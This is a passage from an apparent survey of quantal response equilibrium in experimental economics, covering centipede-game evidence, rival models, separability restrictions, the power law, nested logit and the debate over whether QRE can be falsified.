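| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

As in the three-move game, the chance of later errors makes passing at the start worth more than taking, here by about 98 cents. The model predicts that a third of first movers will take immediately, but only 7 percent did. At the third move, however, subjects took far more often than the model predicts.

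A six-move version raised the stakes further. The last mover could take $12.80 or pass and receive $6.40. With a λ of 0.69, about 99 percent should take, but only 85 percent did, which implies a λ of about 0.27. Errors at the end of the game became rarer as the stakes rose, but much less quickly than the logit formula predicts. Goeree and colleagues respond by making choices depend on ratios of payoffs instead of differences, but their best fit still predicts 37 percent taking at the third move of the shorter game. In other experiments, with prizes worth thousands of dollars, subjects took earlier than in ordinary centipede games, but many still passed at the first move.

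### Against rival models on the same data

QRE is not the only model that allows mistakes, and some of its rivals drop the assumption that players know how often others err.

QRE's equilibrium assumption is least plausible when people play a game for the first time. James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown collected published experiments on such unrepeated games and compared several models in papers from 2010 and 2017. They estimated each model's parameters on some of the games and scored its predictions on the rest, which penalises parameters that fit one game but not the next. *Quantal level-k* predicted more accurately than QRE and the other models. It assumes that players choose noisily, as in the logit model, but reason only one or two steps ahead. The result supports noisy choice but counts against the equilibrium assumption, at least for beginners.

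Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, separated the two ingredients in a single experiment. At Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, 192 subjects each played six centipede games of six moves each, in three formats. In the direct format, players moved in turn. In the full format, each player decided in advance what to do at all three of their decision points, which gives eight possible plans. In the reduced format, each player chose only where to stop, if anywhere, which gives four.

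The researchers fitted three models. Agent QRE has noise and correct beliefs. The *dynamic cognitive hierarchy* has players at different levels of sophistication, each of whom best-responds in the belief that everyone else is at a lower level and updates that belief as the game proceeds. Players at level 0 choose at random. The third model, *quantal dynamic cognitive hierarchy*, adds logit noise to the second. These are the log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero means a better fit:

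| Format | Agent QRE | Cognitive hierarchy | Hierarchy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −975 | −1009 | −920 |
| Full | −1789 | −1939 | −1786 |
| Reduced | −1194 | −1311 | −1166 |
| All three | −3986 | −4270 | −3927 |

Agent QRE and the hierarchy without noise each have one parameter, and agent QRE fits better in every format. So in these data, allowing for noisy choice matters more than allowing for mistaken beliefs. The combined model has two parameters, the precision and the average level of sophistication. It fits significantly better than agent QRE overall and in two of the three formats, and the two fit nearly equally well in the full format. Goeree and colleagues mention other evidence that people underestimate how sophisticated others are, as the hierarchy assumes.

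The formats also allow a test that does not depend on fit. Hu and colleagues explain that agent QRE generally predicts earlier stopping in the direct format than in the other two. A player who reaches the last move in the direct format faces the full cost of passing. A player who chooses a plan in advance discounts that cost by the small chance of reaching the last move, and so makes the mistake of passing there more often. On average, games ended at stage 3.86 in both the direct and the full format, and at stage 4.00 in the reduced format. The predicted difference between direct and reduced play appears in the data, but the predicted difference between direct and full play appears in only one of the six games. Subjects had no feedback between games in the full and reduced formats, so they had little chance to learn the frequencies that an equilibrium assumes they know.

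In an experiment that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008, subjects gained plenty of experience, since each played one game for 200 rounds. The experiment used twelve games, each with two actions per player and only a mixed Nash equilibrium. There were 108 groups of eight subjects, four in each role, with random matching within the group. Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium with logit QRE, using one λ for all twelve games, and with three other theories. In two of these, players respond to small samples of past outcomes. In the third, *impulse balance*, players adjust to the payoffs they have missed, and losses weigh more than gains. Selten and Chmura ranked QRE fourth of the five theories, ahead of only Nash equilibrium.

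Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalysed the data in 2011 and corrected some errors. They found that Nash equilibrium did clearly worst and that the other four theories did about equally well. Impulse balance has loss aversion built in, and when they added the same loss aversion to the other three, those theories did better than impulse balance on data from other experiments. Goeree helped develop QRE, but the ranking depended on the corrected calculations, which anyone with the data can repeat.

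*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) tests a richer model on the same twelve games. The model starts from *correlated equilibrium*, in which an imaginary mediator draws a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player, and neither can gain by disobeying. It relaxes this by letting each player gain a little from disobeying, up to a limit called the slack, and then picks the most random joint distribution of actions that respects both players' limits.

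They measured fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(observed frequency / predicted frequency) over the observed outcomes. It is zero for a perfect fit. Averaged over the twelve games, the results were:

| Model | Parameters fitted per game | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.0847 |
| Logit QRE | 1 | 0.0093 |
| Correlated QRE, one common slack | 1 | 0.0072 |
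| Correlated QRE, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per action | 4 | 0.0040 |

The richest version of correlated QRE reduces divergence from logit QRE's 0.0093 to 0.0040, or by 57 percent. But a game with two actions for each player has four possible outcomes, whose frequencies sum to one, so the data for each game contain only three free numbers, and the richest version has four parameters to fit them. Zhao and colleagues also scored every model on the data used to fit it, so the result doesn't show which would predict new data better. It is fairer to compare the two models with one parameter, where the gap is smaller, with a divergence of 0.0072 for correlated QRE and 0.0093 for logit QRE. Correlated QRE fits better in six games, logit QRE fits better in five, and they tie in one. Logit QRE fits better than the richest version in three games, and in two of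 those its divergence is only 0.0002.

It is also unclear how to interpret the extra fit. Selten and Chmura's subjects had no mediator, and their data can look correlated even if every player chose independently. If some groups favour one pair of actions and other groups favour another, the average over groups shows a correlation.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the twelve games to six OpenAI language models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and asked for a single decision with no history. When the language models played each other, the mean divergence was 0.243 for logit QRE, about 26 times the figure for people, and 0.235 for the richest correlated model, about 59 times the figure for people. Neither theory describes the language models' play well, though unlike the human subjects, they did not have 200 rounds to approach an equilibrium.

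The twelve games also form six pairs, and the two games in a pair differ only by constants that a player's own choice cannot affect. In the first pair, Selten and Chmura added 4 points to Row's payoffs whenever Column plays Right, and 4 points to Column's payoffs whenever Row plays Up:

| | Left, first game | Right, first game | Left, second game | Right, second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row: Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 | 10, 12 | 4, 22 |
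| Row: Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 | 9, 9 | 14, 8 |

Two laboratory games had different payoffs, but each player's gain from switching actions, given the other player's action, was the same in both. They therefore have the same Nash equilibrium, with Up at 9 percent and Left at 91 percent. Structural QRE also makes the same prediction for both games if the noise has the same distribution in each. But subjects chose Up 8 percent and Left 69 percent of the time in the first game, and 14 and 56 percent in the second. A logit model with a separate λ for each game can fit part of this difference, but no λ fits the second game exactly. Logit predicts that players choose the action with the higher average payoff at least half the time. When Row plays Up 14 percent of the time, Right earns Column about half a point more than Left on average, yet Column players chose Left more than half the time.

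## What separability rules out

Structural QRE predicts the same play in both games of Selten and Chmura's first pair because, with separable noise, a bonus that a player's own choice cannot affect has no influence on that choice. Goeree and colleagues derive this restriction in their 2005 paper together with two others:

- *Translation invariance*: Pⱼ(U₁ + c, …, U_J + c) = Pⱼ(U₁, …, U_J). This holds for any constant c.
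- *Symmetry*: ∂Pⱼ/∂Uₖ = ∂Pₖ/∂Uⱼ. A small rise in action k's payoff takes as much probability from action j as the same rise in j's payoff takes from k.
- *Strong substitutability*: (−1)^m ∂^m Pⱼ / ∂Uₖ₁ … ∂Uₖₘ ≥ 0 for any m different actions other than j. With m = 1, a rise in one action's payoff never makes another action more likely.

### Where the restrictions come from

In each noise draw, the player chooses the action with the highest sum of payoff and noise. If action k's payoff rises by one cent, the player switches to k in the draws where k was less than a cent behind the chosen action. The choice stays the same in every other draw, so no other action can be chosen more often. This is strong substitutability with m = 1.

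When m is 2, the restriction concerns how much probability one action loses when another action's payoff rises. Suppose that three actions are worth $1 each and λ is 1 per dollar, so that each has a probability of 33 percent under logit. Raising the second action to $2 cuts the first action's probability to 21 percent. If the third action is worth $3 instead, the same change cuts the first action's probability only from 11 to 9 percent. When the third action is worth more, the first has the highest noisy payoff in fewer draws, so there are fewer draws in which its margin is small enough for the second action's increase to reverse.

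Symmetry concerns the noise draws in which actions j and k are nearly tied for first place. A one-cent rise in k's payoff switches the choice from j to k in the draws where j led by less than a cent, and a one-cent rise in j's payoff switches it from k to j in the draws where k led by less than a cent. These two groups of draws lie on either side of the boundary where j and k tie. As the increase shrinks, the probability of a switch divided by the size of the increase approaches the density of the noise along that boundary in both cases.

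The integral for P₁ with three actions gives the same result. Differentiating it with respect to U₂ removes the integral over x₂ and fixes x₂ at its upper limit:

∂P₁/∂U₂ = −∫ ∫ f(t, U₁ − U₂ + t, x₃) dx₃ dt,

where x₃ runs up to U₁ − U₃ + t. Writing s for U₁ − U₂ + t turns this into the formula for ∂P₂/∂U₁. Under logit both derivatives equal −λP₁P₂. With payoffs of $1, $2 and $3 and λ at 1, an extra cent on the $3 action takes about 0.06 percentage points from the $1 action, and an extra cent on the $1 action takes about 0.06 points from the $3 action.

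Symmetry implies translation invariance. Adding a cent to every payoff changes Pⱼ by the sum of each payoff's effect on Pⱼ. By symmetry, this equals the sum of Uⱼ's effects on all the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. With only two actions, the three restrictions together require only that an action's probability depend on the payoff gap and never fall as the gap grows in its favour. Symmetry adds a further restriction only when a player has at least three actions.

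### The surplus function

All three restrictions can also be read off a single function, the average value of the highest total:

W(U) = E[maxⱼ (Uⱼ + xⱼ)].

Economists call W the *social surplus function*. If Uⱼ rises by a cent, the highest total rises by a cent in the draws that action j already wins and stays the same in nearly all the others. The average therefore rises by Pⱼ cents:

∂W/∂Uⱼ = Pⱼ.

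The choice probabilities are thus the *gradient* of W, the list of its slopes in each payoff. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) credits this result, the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem, to Williams in 1977 and to Daly and Zachary in 1978. Symmetry follows because ∂Pⱼ/∂Uₖ and ∂Pₖ/∂Uⱼ are both the second derivative of W with respect to Uⱼ and Uₖ, and the order of differentiation does not matter. W is also convex, because it is the average over noise draws of the largest of several linear functions of the payoffs. Its slope in each payoff therefore never falls as that payoff rises, so an action never becomes less likely when its own payoff rises.

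Under logit with noise that averages zero, W is (1/λ) ln Σₖ e^(λUₖ). For payoffs of $1, $2 and $3 at λ = 1, this is $3.41, although the player earns $2.58 on average from the payoff table. If the noise is private taste, the other 83 cents is the value of being able to pick the action the player likes most that day. If the noise is error, the player never receives the 83 cents, which appears in W because players tend to choose the actions they overrate.

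*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) shows that W(U) is also the largest value of Σⱼ pⱼUⱼ + S(p) that the player can reach by choosing the probabilities p, where S is a *generalized entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Under logit, S is −(1/λ) Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, which equals 83 cents in the example. A player with separable noise therefore chooses like a player without noise who gives up some money for variety. Allen and Rehbeck (2021), in *A Generalization of Quantal Response Equilibrium via Perturbed Utility*, use this to rewrite any QRE as a Nash equilibrium between players who like to randomise.

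Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018) apply the gradient result to games in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*. They point out that a player has the same surplus function in two games only if the noise distribution is the same in both.

### Actions that help each other

Symmetry and translation invariance also hold for players who like to randomise in ways that no separable noise can reproduce. Suppose that a player chooses between a low, a medium and a high bid with expected payoffs U_L, U_M and U_H, and sets the probabilities to maximise

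p_L U_L + p_M U_M + p_H U_H − (p_L − 1/3)² − 4(p_M − p_H)².

The last term makes the player want to use the medium and high bids about equally. If all three bids have the same expected payoff, each has a probability of one third. Raising the high bid's expected payoff by a dollar changes the probabilities to 8 percent for low, 43 for medium and 49 for high. The medium bid gains ten points although its own payoff did not change. Separable noise cannot produce this, because for any given noise draw, raising the high bid's payoff never switches the player's choice from low to medium.

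Allen and Rehbeck prove that their model allows complementarity, where raising one action's payoff makes another action more likely. Their example is theoretical, so it does not show that anyone plays this way. Goeree and colleagues also see no reason in principle why raising one action's payoff should make every other action less likely.

Evidence against substitutability exists outside games. Adding an option to a menu has the same effect as raising its payoff from a level so low that nobody would choose it, so under separable noise a new option can't make an old one more popular. But in 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people chose a product more often after the researchers added an alternative that was worse than that product in every respect, but not worse than its rival in every respect. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* cites their work as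 a difficulty for logit, but the difficulty applies to all separable noise, because no joint distribution of the noise gives a new option this effect. A defender could reply that the new option changed how people valued the old ones, so the old options' payoffs were not constant. This reply is less convincing for a laboratory game, where the experimenter sets the payoffs in cash.

### Adding dollars and multiplying them

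Translation invariance is the most controversial of the three restrictions because the main alternative to logit breaks it. The *power law* raises each expected payoff to an exponent r before applying Luce's ratio rule:

Pⱼ = Uⱼ^r / Σₖ Uₖ^r.

With λ at 1 per dollar and r at 1.44, logit and the power law agree on a choice between $1 and $2, but not on what happens when the payoffs change:

| Expected payoffs | Better action, logit | Better action, power law |
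|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | 73% | 73% |
| $101 and $102 | 73% | 50% |
| $2 and $4 | 88% | 73% |

Logit choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two payoffs, while power-law probabilities depend only on their ratio. Doubling both payoffs therefore leaves the power-law probabilities unchanged, and adding $100 to both brings them close to one half.

No sensible choice rule can be unaffected both by rescaling all payoffs and by adding the same amount to each. Friedman and Mauersberger report a proof by Friedman, and a simple case shows why. If rescaling made no difference, a player would choose the better action as often from $1 and $2 as from $10 and $20. If subtracting $9 from both payoffs also made no difference, the frequency would be the same for $1 and $11. But a player should choose the better action more often when it is worth $11 instead of $2 and the other is still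 worth $1. Researchers therefore have to decide whether errors depend on the dollar difference between payoffs or on their ratio.

Goeree and colleagues describe a 25-cent error as likelier in larger decisions, which is an argument for making errors depend on proportional payoff differences. The argument is most persuasive when payoffs are hard to work out. People can tell a certain $101 from a certain $102, but they could easily miss a dollar's difference between two risky actions worth about $100 each.

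The power law is a model of separable noise in which the noise is added to the logarithm of the payoff. Suppose a random factor multiplies each expected payoff and the player takes the action with the highest product. The logarithm of the product is ln Uⱼ plus the logarithm of the random factor, so the player chooses as if noise had been added to ln Uⱼ. If that noise has the extreme-value distribution, the logit formula applies with ln Uⱼ in place of Uⱼ and precision r, so the probability of each action is proportional to e^(r ln Uⱼ), which equals Uⱼ^r. In dollars, the noise grows with the payoff, so no fixed distribution of dollar noise can produce the power law.

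The power law also violates symmetry. If two of the actions are worth $1 and $3, adding a cent to the $1 action lowers the probability of the $3 action three times as much as adding a cent to the $3 action lowers the probability of the $1 action. This seems reasonable, since a cent is a larger share of $1 than of $3. The power law still satisfies strong substitutability, because raising a payoff also raises its logarithm.

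The best-known evidence on large stakes comes from individual choices without an opponent. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave subjects a list of choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one, and multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. In the fifth choice, the safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10, each with even odds. The riskier lottery was worth 17.5 cents more on average, or $15.75 more when prizes were 90 times as large. Under logit with λ at 1 per dollar, a player who cares only about average earnings would take the riskier lottery 54 percent of the time at the low stakes, and would choose the safer one only about once in seven million choices at the high stakes.

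Subjects became much more risk averse when the larger prizes were real, and Goeree and colleagues report that subjects' choices did not become less variable. The power law fitted the data better than logit. Two things weaken the result. Most sessions put the low-stakes choices first, so Holt and Laury later collected new data without this order. The estimated noise also depends on the utility function, and subjects' attitude to risk changed with the stakes.

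These data show the effect of multiplying payoffs, not of adding a constant to them. A logit model whose λ is inversely proportional to the stakes would also predict no change when payoffs are multiplied, and it would still satisfy translation invariance. The same limitation applies to the matching pennies experiments in which quadrupling the payoffs did not make subjects clearly more precise.

Selten and Chmura's pairs of games test the constant directly. In the first pair, the bonuses raised Up from 8 to 14 percent and lowered Left from 69 to 56 percent. The power law predicts changes in the same directions, because a bonus brings the ratio of a player's payoffs closer to one. But with an exponent of 6, the changes in its equilibrium are much smaller, with Up rising from 5 to 7 percent and Left falling from 58 to 54 percent.

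Generosity could explain the same movement without any change in the noise. In the second game, Column gives Row 4 more points by playing Right, and Row gives Column 4 more points by playing Up. Players who care a little about each other's earnings would therefore play Right and Up more often, as the subjects did.

The power law also has practical problems that logit avoids. Like Luce's original rule, it fails for negative payoffs, and it assigns zero probability to an action worth exactly zero, which brings back the zero likelihood problem. The researcher must also decide which payments to include in the payoffs. If subjects receive $10 for attending and include it when they compare actions, the choice between $1 and $2 becomes one between $11 and $12, and the predicted frequency of the better action falls from 73 to 53 percent.

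### Near-duplicates

Some well-known objections to logit do not apply to separable noise in general. Under logit, the ratio of two actions' probabilities stays the same whatever else is available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). The power law also has this property, but most other noise distributions do not, including independent normal noise with three or more actions.

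Gérard Debreu objected in a 1960 review of Luce's book that a duplicate of an existing option should not compete equally with everything else. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* uses the standard example of a train worth 1 and a bus worth 0.9, with λ equal to 1. With one bus, a logit player takes the train 52 percent of the time. Adding a second, identical bus lowers the train's share to 36 percent, because the ratio of each bus's share to the train's share stays the same. With a hundred buses, the train's share is 1 percent. One would expect the second bus to take passengers only from the first.

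This matters in games because an experimenter can list a strategy more than once, as in the effort game with two identical buttons for low effort. It also matters for prices and bids. If a firm can charge $1.00, $1.01 or $5.00 and $1.01 becomes more profitable, logit predicts that the other two prices lose probability in proportion to their current shares, even though $1.00 is a much closer substitute for $1.01 than $5.00 is.

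### Correlated perturbations

Correlation between the perturbations can weaken competition between unlike actions while the noise stays separable. If all the buses share nearly the same perturbation, one that beats the train in a given draw does so along with all the others, and adding more buses changes little. Nested logit works this way. The train has a group of its own, the buses form another, and a parameter η between 0 and 1 sets how independent the noise is within a group. At η = 1 the model is ordinary logit. For K buses, the train's probability is

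e^(U_T) / (e^(U_T) + K^η e^(U_B)),

where U_T and U_B are the payoffs of the train and of each bus. As η approaches zero, so does the effect of extra buses. The correlation between the perturbations of two buses is 1 − η², or 0.99 when η is 0.1.

Correlated perturbations do not always solve the red bus/blue bus problem. If normal perturbations have the same positive correlation between every pair of actions, each one is the sum of a common part and an independent part. The common part cancels when actions are compared, so the choice probabilities are those of independent noise with a smaller variance. To solve the problem, the buses' perturbations must be more closely correlated with each other than with the train's.

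*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* avoids choosing a correlation in advance. Players in its model know how the noise on each action is distributed, but not how the noises move together, because they see only the payoffs of the actions they take. Each player assumes the joint distribution that is most favourable, meaning the one that maximises the surplus W. Under this distribution an action tends to have its good draws when the others have bad ones. If action j has probability pⱼ, the player chooses it on the top pⱼ share of its draws. For every action in use, the payoff plus the noise at this cutoff must be equal:

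Uⱼ + Fⱼ⁻¹(1 − pⱼ) = the same number for all j,

where Fⱼ⁻¹(1 − pⱼ) is the noise level that a share pⱼ of the action's draws exceed.

Strongly dependent noise can produce exact logit choices, including IIA. If the noise on each action is exponential with scale γ, the dependence can make Uⱼ − γ ln pⱼ equal across actions, which is logit with λ = 1/γ. If the noise is uniform over a range of width γ, the dependence can make Uⱼ − γpⱼ equal, which is Rosenthal's linear rule with t = 1/γ.

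The paper's empirical section contains the train example and two invented games with two actions each. It has no data from subjects. In the train example, it compares logit with the optimistic model under uniform noise of width 1. The table adds nested logit with η at 0.1, and independent noise with the same uniform distribution:

| Number of buses | Logit | Optimistic, uniform | Independent, uniform | Nested logit |
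|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* emphasises that the train keeps at least a 10 percent share however many buses there are. But independent uniform noise gives the same limit, so the train's lasting share comes from the limited range of the noise, not from the correlation. No bus's total can exceed 1.4, while the train's total does so in a tenth of its draws. In the optimistic model, adding the second bus also cuts the train's share from 55 to 40 percent, nearly as large a fall as under logit. Only nested logit comes close to what Debreu's objection requires.

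In the two invented games, the optimistic model with uniform noise can give an action a probability of exactly zero, while logit gives every action a positive probability. A zero probability could suit data in which nobody chooses that action, but a single observation of it would make the likelihood zero.

Nested logit requires the researcher to know which actions belong together. Allen and Rehbeck suggest a prisoner's dilemma in which a suspect can say nothing, deny involvement or accuse the other, and they group the first two because both are loyal. Prices and bids have a natural order, but many laboratory games label the actions only as Up and Down or Left and Right. Economists who study consumer demand solve the problem by describing products by their attributes, but Goeree and colleagues point out that the actions in an abstract payoff table have no attributes.

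Grouping actions also violates exchangeability, so payoff monotonicity can fail. Suppose two buses are worth 0.9 each, the train is worth 0.8, and η is 0.1. The player then takes the train 46 percent of the time and each bus 27 percent of the time, even though each bus is worth more than the train.

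## Can some noise distribution explain any behaviour?

The example of the train and two buses shows that separable noise can make a player choose a worse action more often than a better one if the researcher decides how the perturbations are related. Haile and colleagues asked how far a researcher could take this, and first circulated their answer in 2003, when many economists regarded QRE's close fit to laboratory data as strong evidence for the model. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong wrote that QRE almost always explained the direction of deviations from Nash equilibrium and should replace Nash as the standard benchmark.

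The theorem that Haile and colleagues published in 2008 concerns any single game with a finite number of players and actions. Take any choice frequencies that give every action a probability above zero. Then:

- some noise that is independent across actions makes these frequencies a structural QRE, and
- some noise that has the same distribution for every action also makes them a structural QRE.

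In both cases the noise has mean zero for every action. I.i.d. noise has to be both independent and identically distributed, and the theorem shows that either condition alone does not rule out any behaviour.

A theory is *falsifiable* if it rules out some possible observations. Structural QRE with unrestricted noise therefore isn't falsifiable in a single game, however many times subjects play it. Excluding choice probabilities of exactly zero makes little practical difference, because no finite sample can distinguish zero from a very small probability.

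The equilibrium condition requires each player's choices to match what the others expect, but it doesn't rule out any behaviour in a single game. The researcher starts from the observed frequencies, which fix the expected payoff of every action. The noise then only has to turn one list of payoffs into one list of probabilities for each player, and each player can have different noise. If it does so for everyone, the expectations are automatically correct. Translation invariance, symmetry and substitutability don't rule anything out either, because each relates a player's choices at different payoffs under the same noise, and a single game gives only one set of expected payoffs per player.

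### Independent shocks with different distributions

Suppose two actions are worth $1 and $2, and subjects choose the $1 action 90 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues (2005) show how to construct noise that produces this behaviour. The $2 action has no noise, while the $1 action receives a shock of $2 with probability 0.9 and −$18 with probability 0.1. The average shock is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0, as the model requires. With the shock included, the $1 action is worth $3 with probability 0.9 and −$17 otherwise, so the player chooses it 90 percent of the time.

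The definition of structural QRE requires noise with a density, which these shocks lack. Replacing each possible value with a narrow normal distribution around it gives them one. If each distribution has a standard deviation of 10 cents, totals that were a dollar apart almost never change order. Haile and colleagues showed in their first draft that such noise can match the frequencies exactly.

The same method works in a game. In the matching pennies game with a $9 prize, no positive λ fits Row playing Up 75 percent of the time and Column playing Left 10 percent of the time. Given Column's choices, Down is worth 80 cents more to Row than Up. If Up has a shock of $1 with probability 0.75 and −$3 with probability 0.25, Row plays Up 75 percent of the time. Given Row's choices, Right is worth $1 more to Column than Left. If Left has a shock of $2 with probability 0.1 and about −22 cents with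 probability 0.9, Column plays Left 10 percent of the time. Both players respond to the frequencies the other actually produces, so these frequencies are a structural QRE.

With more than two actions, the researcher ranks the actions and makes each one's good shock large enough to beat everything below it in the ranking. Suppose three actions are worth $1, $2 and $3, and subjects choose them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time:

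| Action | Shock | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 with probability 0.5, otherwise −$4 | $5 or −$3 |
| $2 | $2 with probability 0.6, otherwise −$3 | $4 or −$1 |
| $3 | none | $3 |

The player takes the $1 action whenever that action has its good shock, which is half the time. Otherwise, the player takes the $2 action if it has its good shock, which happens 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the time. The player takes the $3 action the remaining 20 percent of the time.

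### Identical distributions with dependent shocks

Noise with the same distribution for both actions can also lead a player to choose the $1 action over the $2 action 90 percent of the time. Let the shock on the $2 action, ξ, be equally likely to fall anywhere between −$10 and $10. Let the shock on the $1 action be ξ + $2, or ξ − $18 if ξ + $2 is above $10.

If ξ is $3, the shock on the $1 action is $5. The total is $6 for the $1 action and $5 for the $2 action, so the player takes the $1 action. If ξ is $9, the shock on the $1 action would be $11, so it becomes −$9. The totals are then −$8 and $11, and the player takes the $2 action. The player takes the $1 action whenever ξ is below $8, which is 90 percent of the range.

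Each shock on its own is uniform between −$10 and $10. The shock on the $1 action is $2 higher than the other nine times out of ten and $18 lower otherwise, as in the construction with independent shocks. Only the difference between the shocks affects the choice, so giving them identical distributions doesn't restrict the player's behaviour. The correlation between them, about 0.46, wouldn't look suspicious.

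Haile and colleagues extend this to any number of actions by shifting ξ by a different amount for each one. For payoffs of $1, $2 and $3 and frequencies of 50, 30 and 20 percent, shifts of $10, $4 and zero work:

| ξ | Shock on $1 action | Shock on $2 action | Shock on $3 action | Player takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 0 | ξ + 10 | ξ + 4 | ξ | $1 action |
| 0 to 6 | ξ − 10 | ξ + 4 | ξ | $2 action |
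| 6 to 10 | ξ − 10 | ξ − 16 | ξ | $3 action |

The three intervals cover 50, 30 and 20 percent of the range. The range has to be wide enough that the player chooses the action with the highest shock despite the differences in payoff, so rare actions and large payoff differences require larger shocks.

### How strange the noise has to be

A shock of −$18 is odd in a choice between $1 and $2, but the noise must average zero, so some such shock is unavoidable. Suppose a player chooses the worse of two actions with frequency p, although it pays g dollars less. Whenever the player chooses it, the noise must favour it by at least g. For the noise to average zero, it must count against that action by an average of at least pg/(1 − p) the rest of the time. At a frequency of 90 percent, this minimum is nine times the payoff gap. At 55 percent it is only 1.2 times the gap, so fairly ordinary noise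 could explain a mild preference for the worse action.

Less contrived noise can also favour poor actions. Independent normal shocks with unequal variances can make the worst of three actions more popular than the second-best, as in the earlier example, and larger variances can make it the most popular of all. Goeree and colleagues keep the payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, set the variances to 100, 10 and 0.01, and give probabilities of one half for the worst action and a quarter for each of the others. The exact figures are about 39, 25 and 36 percent, but the worst action is still the most popular. With standard deviations of 30, 20 and 0.1, the probabilities are about 39, 34 and 27 percent, the reverse of the payoff order. A player takes the action with the highest total of payoff and shock, so an action with very variable noise is chosen when its shock is large and positive. Once a negative shock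 is large enough to rule the action out, a larger one makes no difference.

Normal noise can't produce every pattern, though. The difference between two normal shocks is symmetric around zero, so a worse action has a higher total than a better one less than half the time. Players therefore can't choose any action except the best one more than half the time. If subjects chose the $1 action over the $2 action 90 percent of the time, that would refute every version of the model with normal noise. Fitting such data requires lopsided noise, with frequent small gains for the worse action and rare large losses.

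### What the theorem leaves open

Haile and colleagues write that their result "implies no critique of the QRE notion". In their view, it shows that any test of the model also tests further assumptions about the noise. A good fit is informative only if those assumptions rule out a substantial share of possible outcomes, and a poor fit counts against QRE itself only if the researcher has good reason to trust the assumptions.

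The theorem also applies to one person choosing among fixed options, so it covers the random utility models from which QRE developed. Steven Berry showed in 1994 that, for any noise distribution and any choice frequencies, some set of average utilities reproduces those frequencies. That result is useful for studying markets, where the researcher doesn't know what consumers value. Haile and colleagues instead hold the payoffs fixed and choose the noise, which suits laboratory experiments because the experimenter sets the payoffs.

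If any payoffs are compatible with any choice frequencies, researchers cannot infer unknown payoffs from the frequencies in one game. Haile and colleagues consider this unimportant in experiments, because researchers can calculate expected payoffs from the payoff table and the opponents' choices. But it matters when researchers estimate a taste, such as joy of winning or risk aversion, together with λ, because with data from only one game the estimate depends entirely on the assumed noise distribution.

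### The reply: researchers assume i.i.d. noise

Goeree and colleagues answered an early draft of the critique in their 2005 paper. They accept the mathematics and give examples in which unrestricted noise leads to nonsense, including the $1 and $2 case. But every application they discuss assumes i.i.d. noise, under which the worse of two actions can't be the more popular one. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the critique "irrelevant" for this reason. They add that economists who study individual choices with logit and probit models routinely make the same assumption, and that the theorem would apply equally to their work.

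I.i.d. noise makes the model falsifiable in a single game. In ordinary matching pennies, every i.i.d. distribution predicts that both players choose each side half the time, as Nash equilibrium does. If Row, who wins by matching, favoured heads, Column would have to favour tails, and Row would then have to favour tails too, which is a contradiction. A steady 60 percent of heads from either player would therefore rule out every i.i.d. distribution.

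In the game with a $9 prize, i.i.d. noise allows only the frequencies that logit allows with a separate λ for each player. In all of these, Row plays Up more than half the time and Column plays Left less than half the time. If the prize is zero, Row has to play Up less than half the time, and Column has to play Left between one half and two thirds of the time. Random play is the only prediction the two games share, even if the noise is completely different in each.

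*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) keeps the noise i.i.d. and uses risk aversion to explain why both players favoured a safe action. In a single game, noise that was not i.i.d. would have fitted the choice frequencies just as well, so the case for risk aversion depends on the paper's estimates from different games agreeing with each other.

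### Why exchangeable noise is enough

Goeree and colleagues also prove that payoff monotonicity does not require i.i.d. noise. Exchangeable noise, whose joint density stays the same when actions are swapped, is enough.

Their proof starts by showing that choice probabilities depend on the payoffs and not on the names of the actions. Let ψ be a reordering of the actions, and give action j the payoff that action ψ(j) had before. The probability of action j is then

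Pr(U_ψ(j) + xⱼ ≥ U_ψ(k) + xₖ for every k).

Exchangeability means that replacing xⱼ with x_ψ(j) and each xₖ with x_ψ(k) doesn't change this probability. After the replacement, the expression is the probability that ψ(j) has the highest total under the original payoffs. Two actions with equal payoffs are therefore equally likely, and raising the payoff of one makes it more likely than the other.

Pairing each noise draw with one in which two actions swap shocks also shows why this works. Suppose actions worth $1, $2 and $3 have shocks of 2.5, 0.3 and −0.4. Their totals are 3.5, 2.3 and 2.6, so the player takes the $1 action. If the $1 and $3 actions swap shocks, the totals are 0.6, 2.3 and 5.5, and the player takes the $3 action.

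The same is true of every draw that the $1 action wins. After the swap, the $3 action has the shock that was enough for the $1 action to win, plus a higher payoff, so it wins. Exchangeability makes the two draws equally likely, so the $3 action wins at least as often as the $1 action. If the noise has unlimited range, the $3 action wins strictly more often, because it also wins some draws both before and after the swap, such as when the shocks to the $1 and $3 actions are nearly equal and the $2 action's shock is low.

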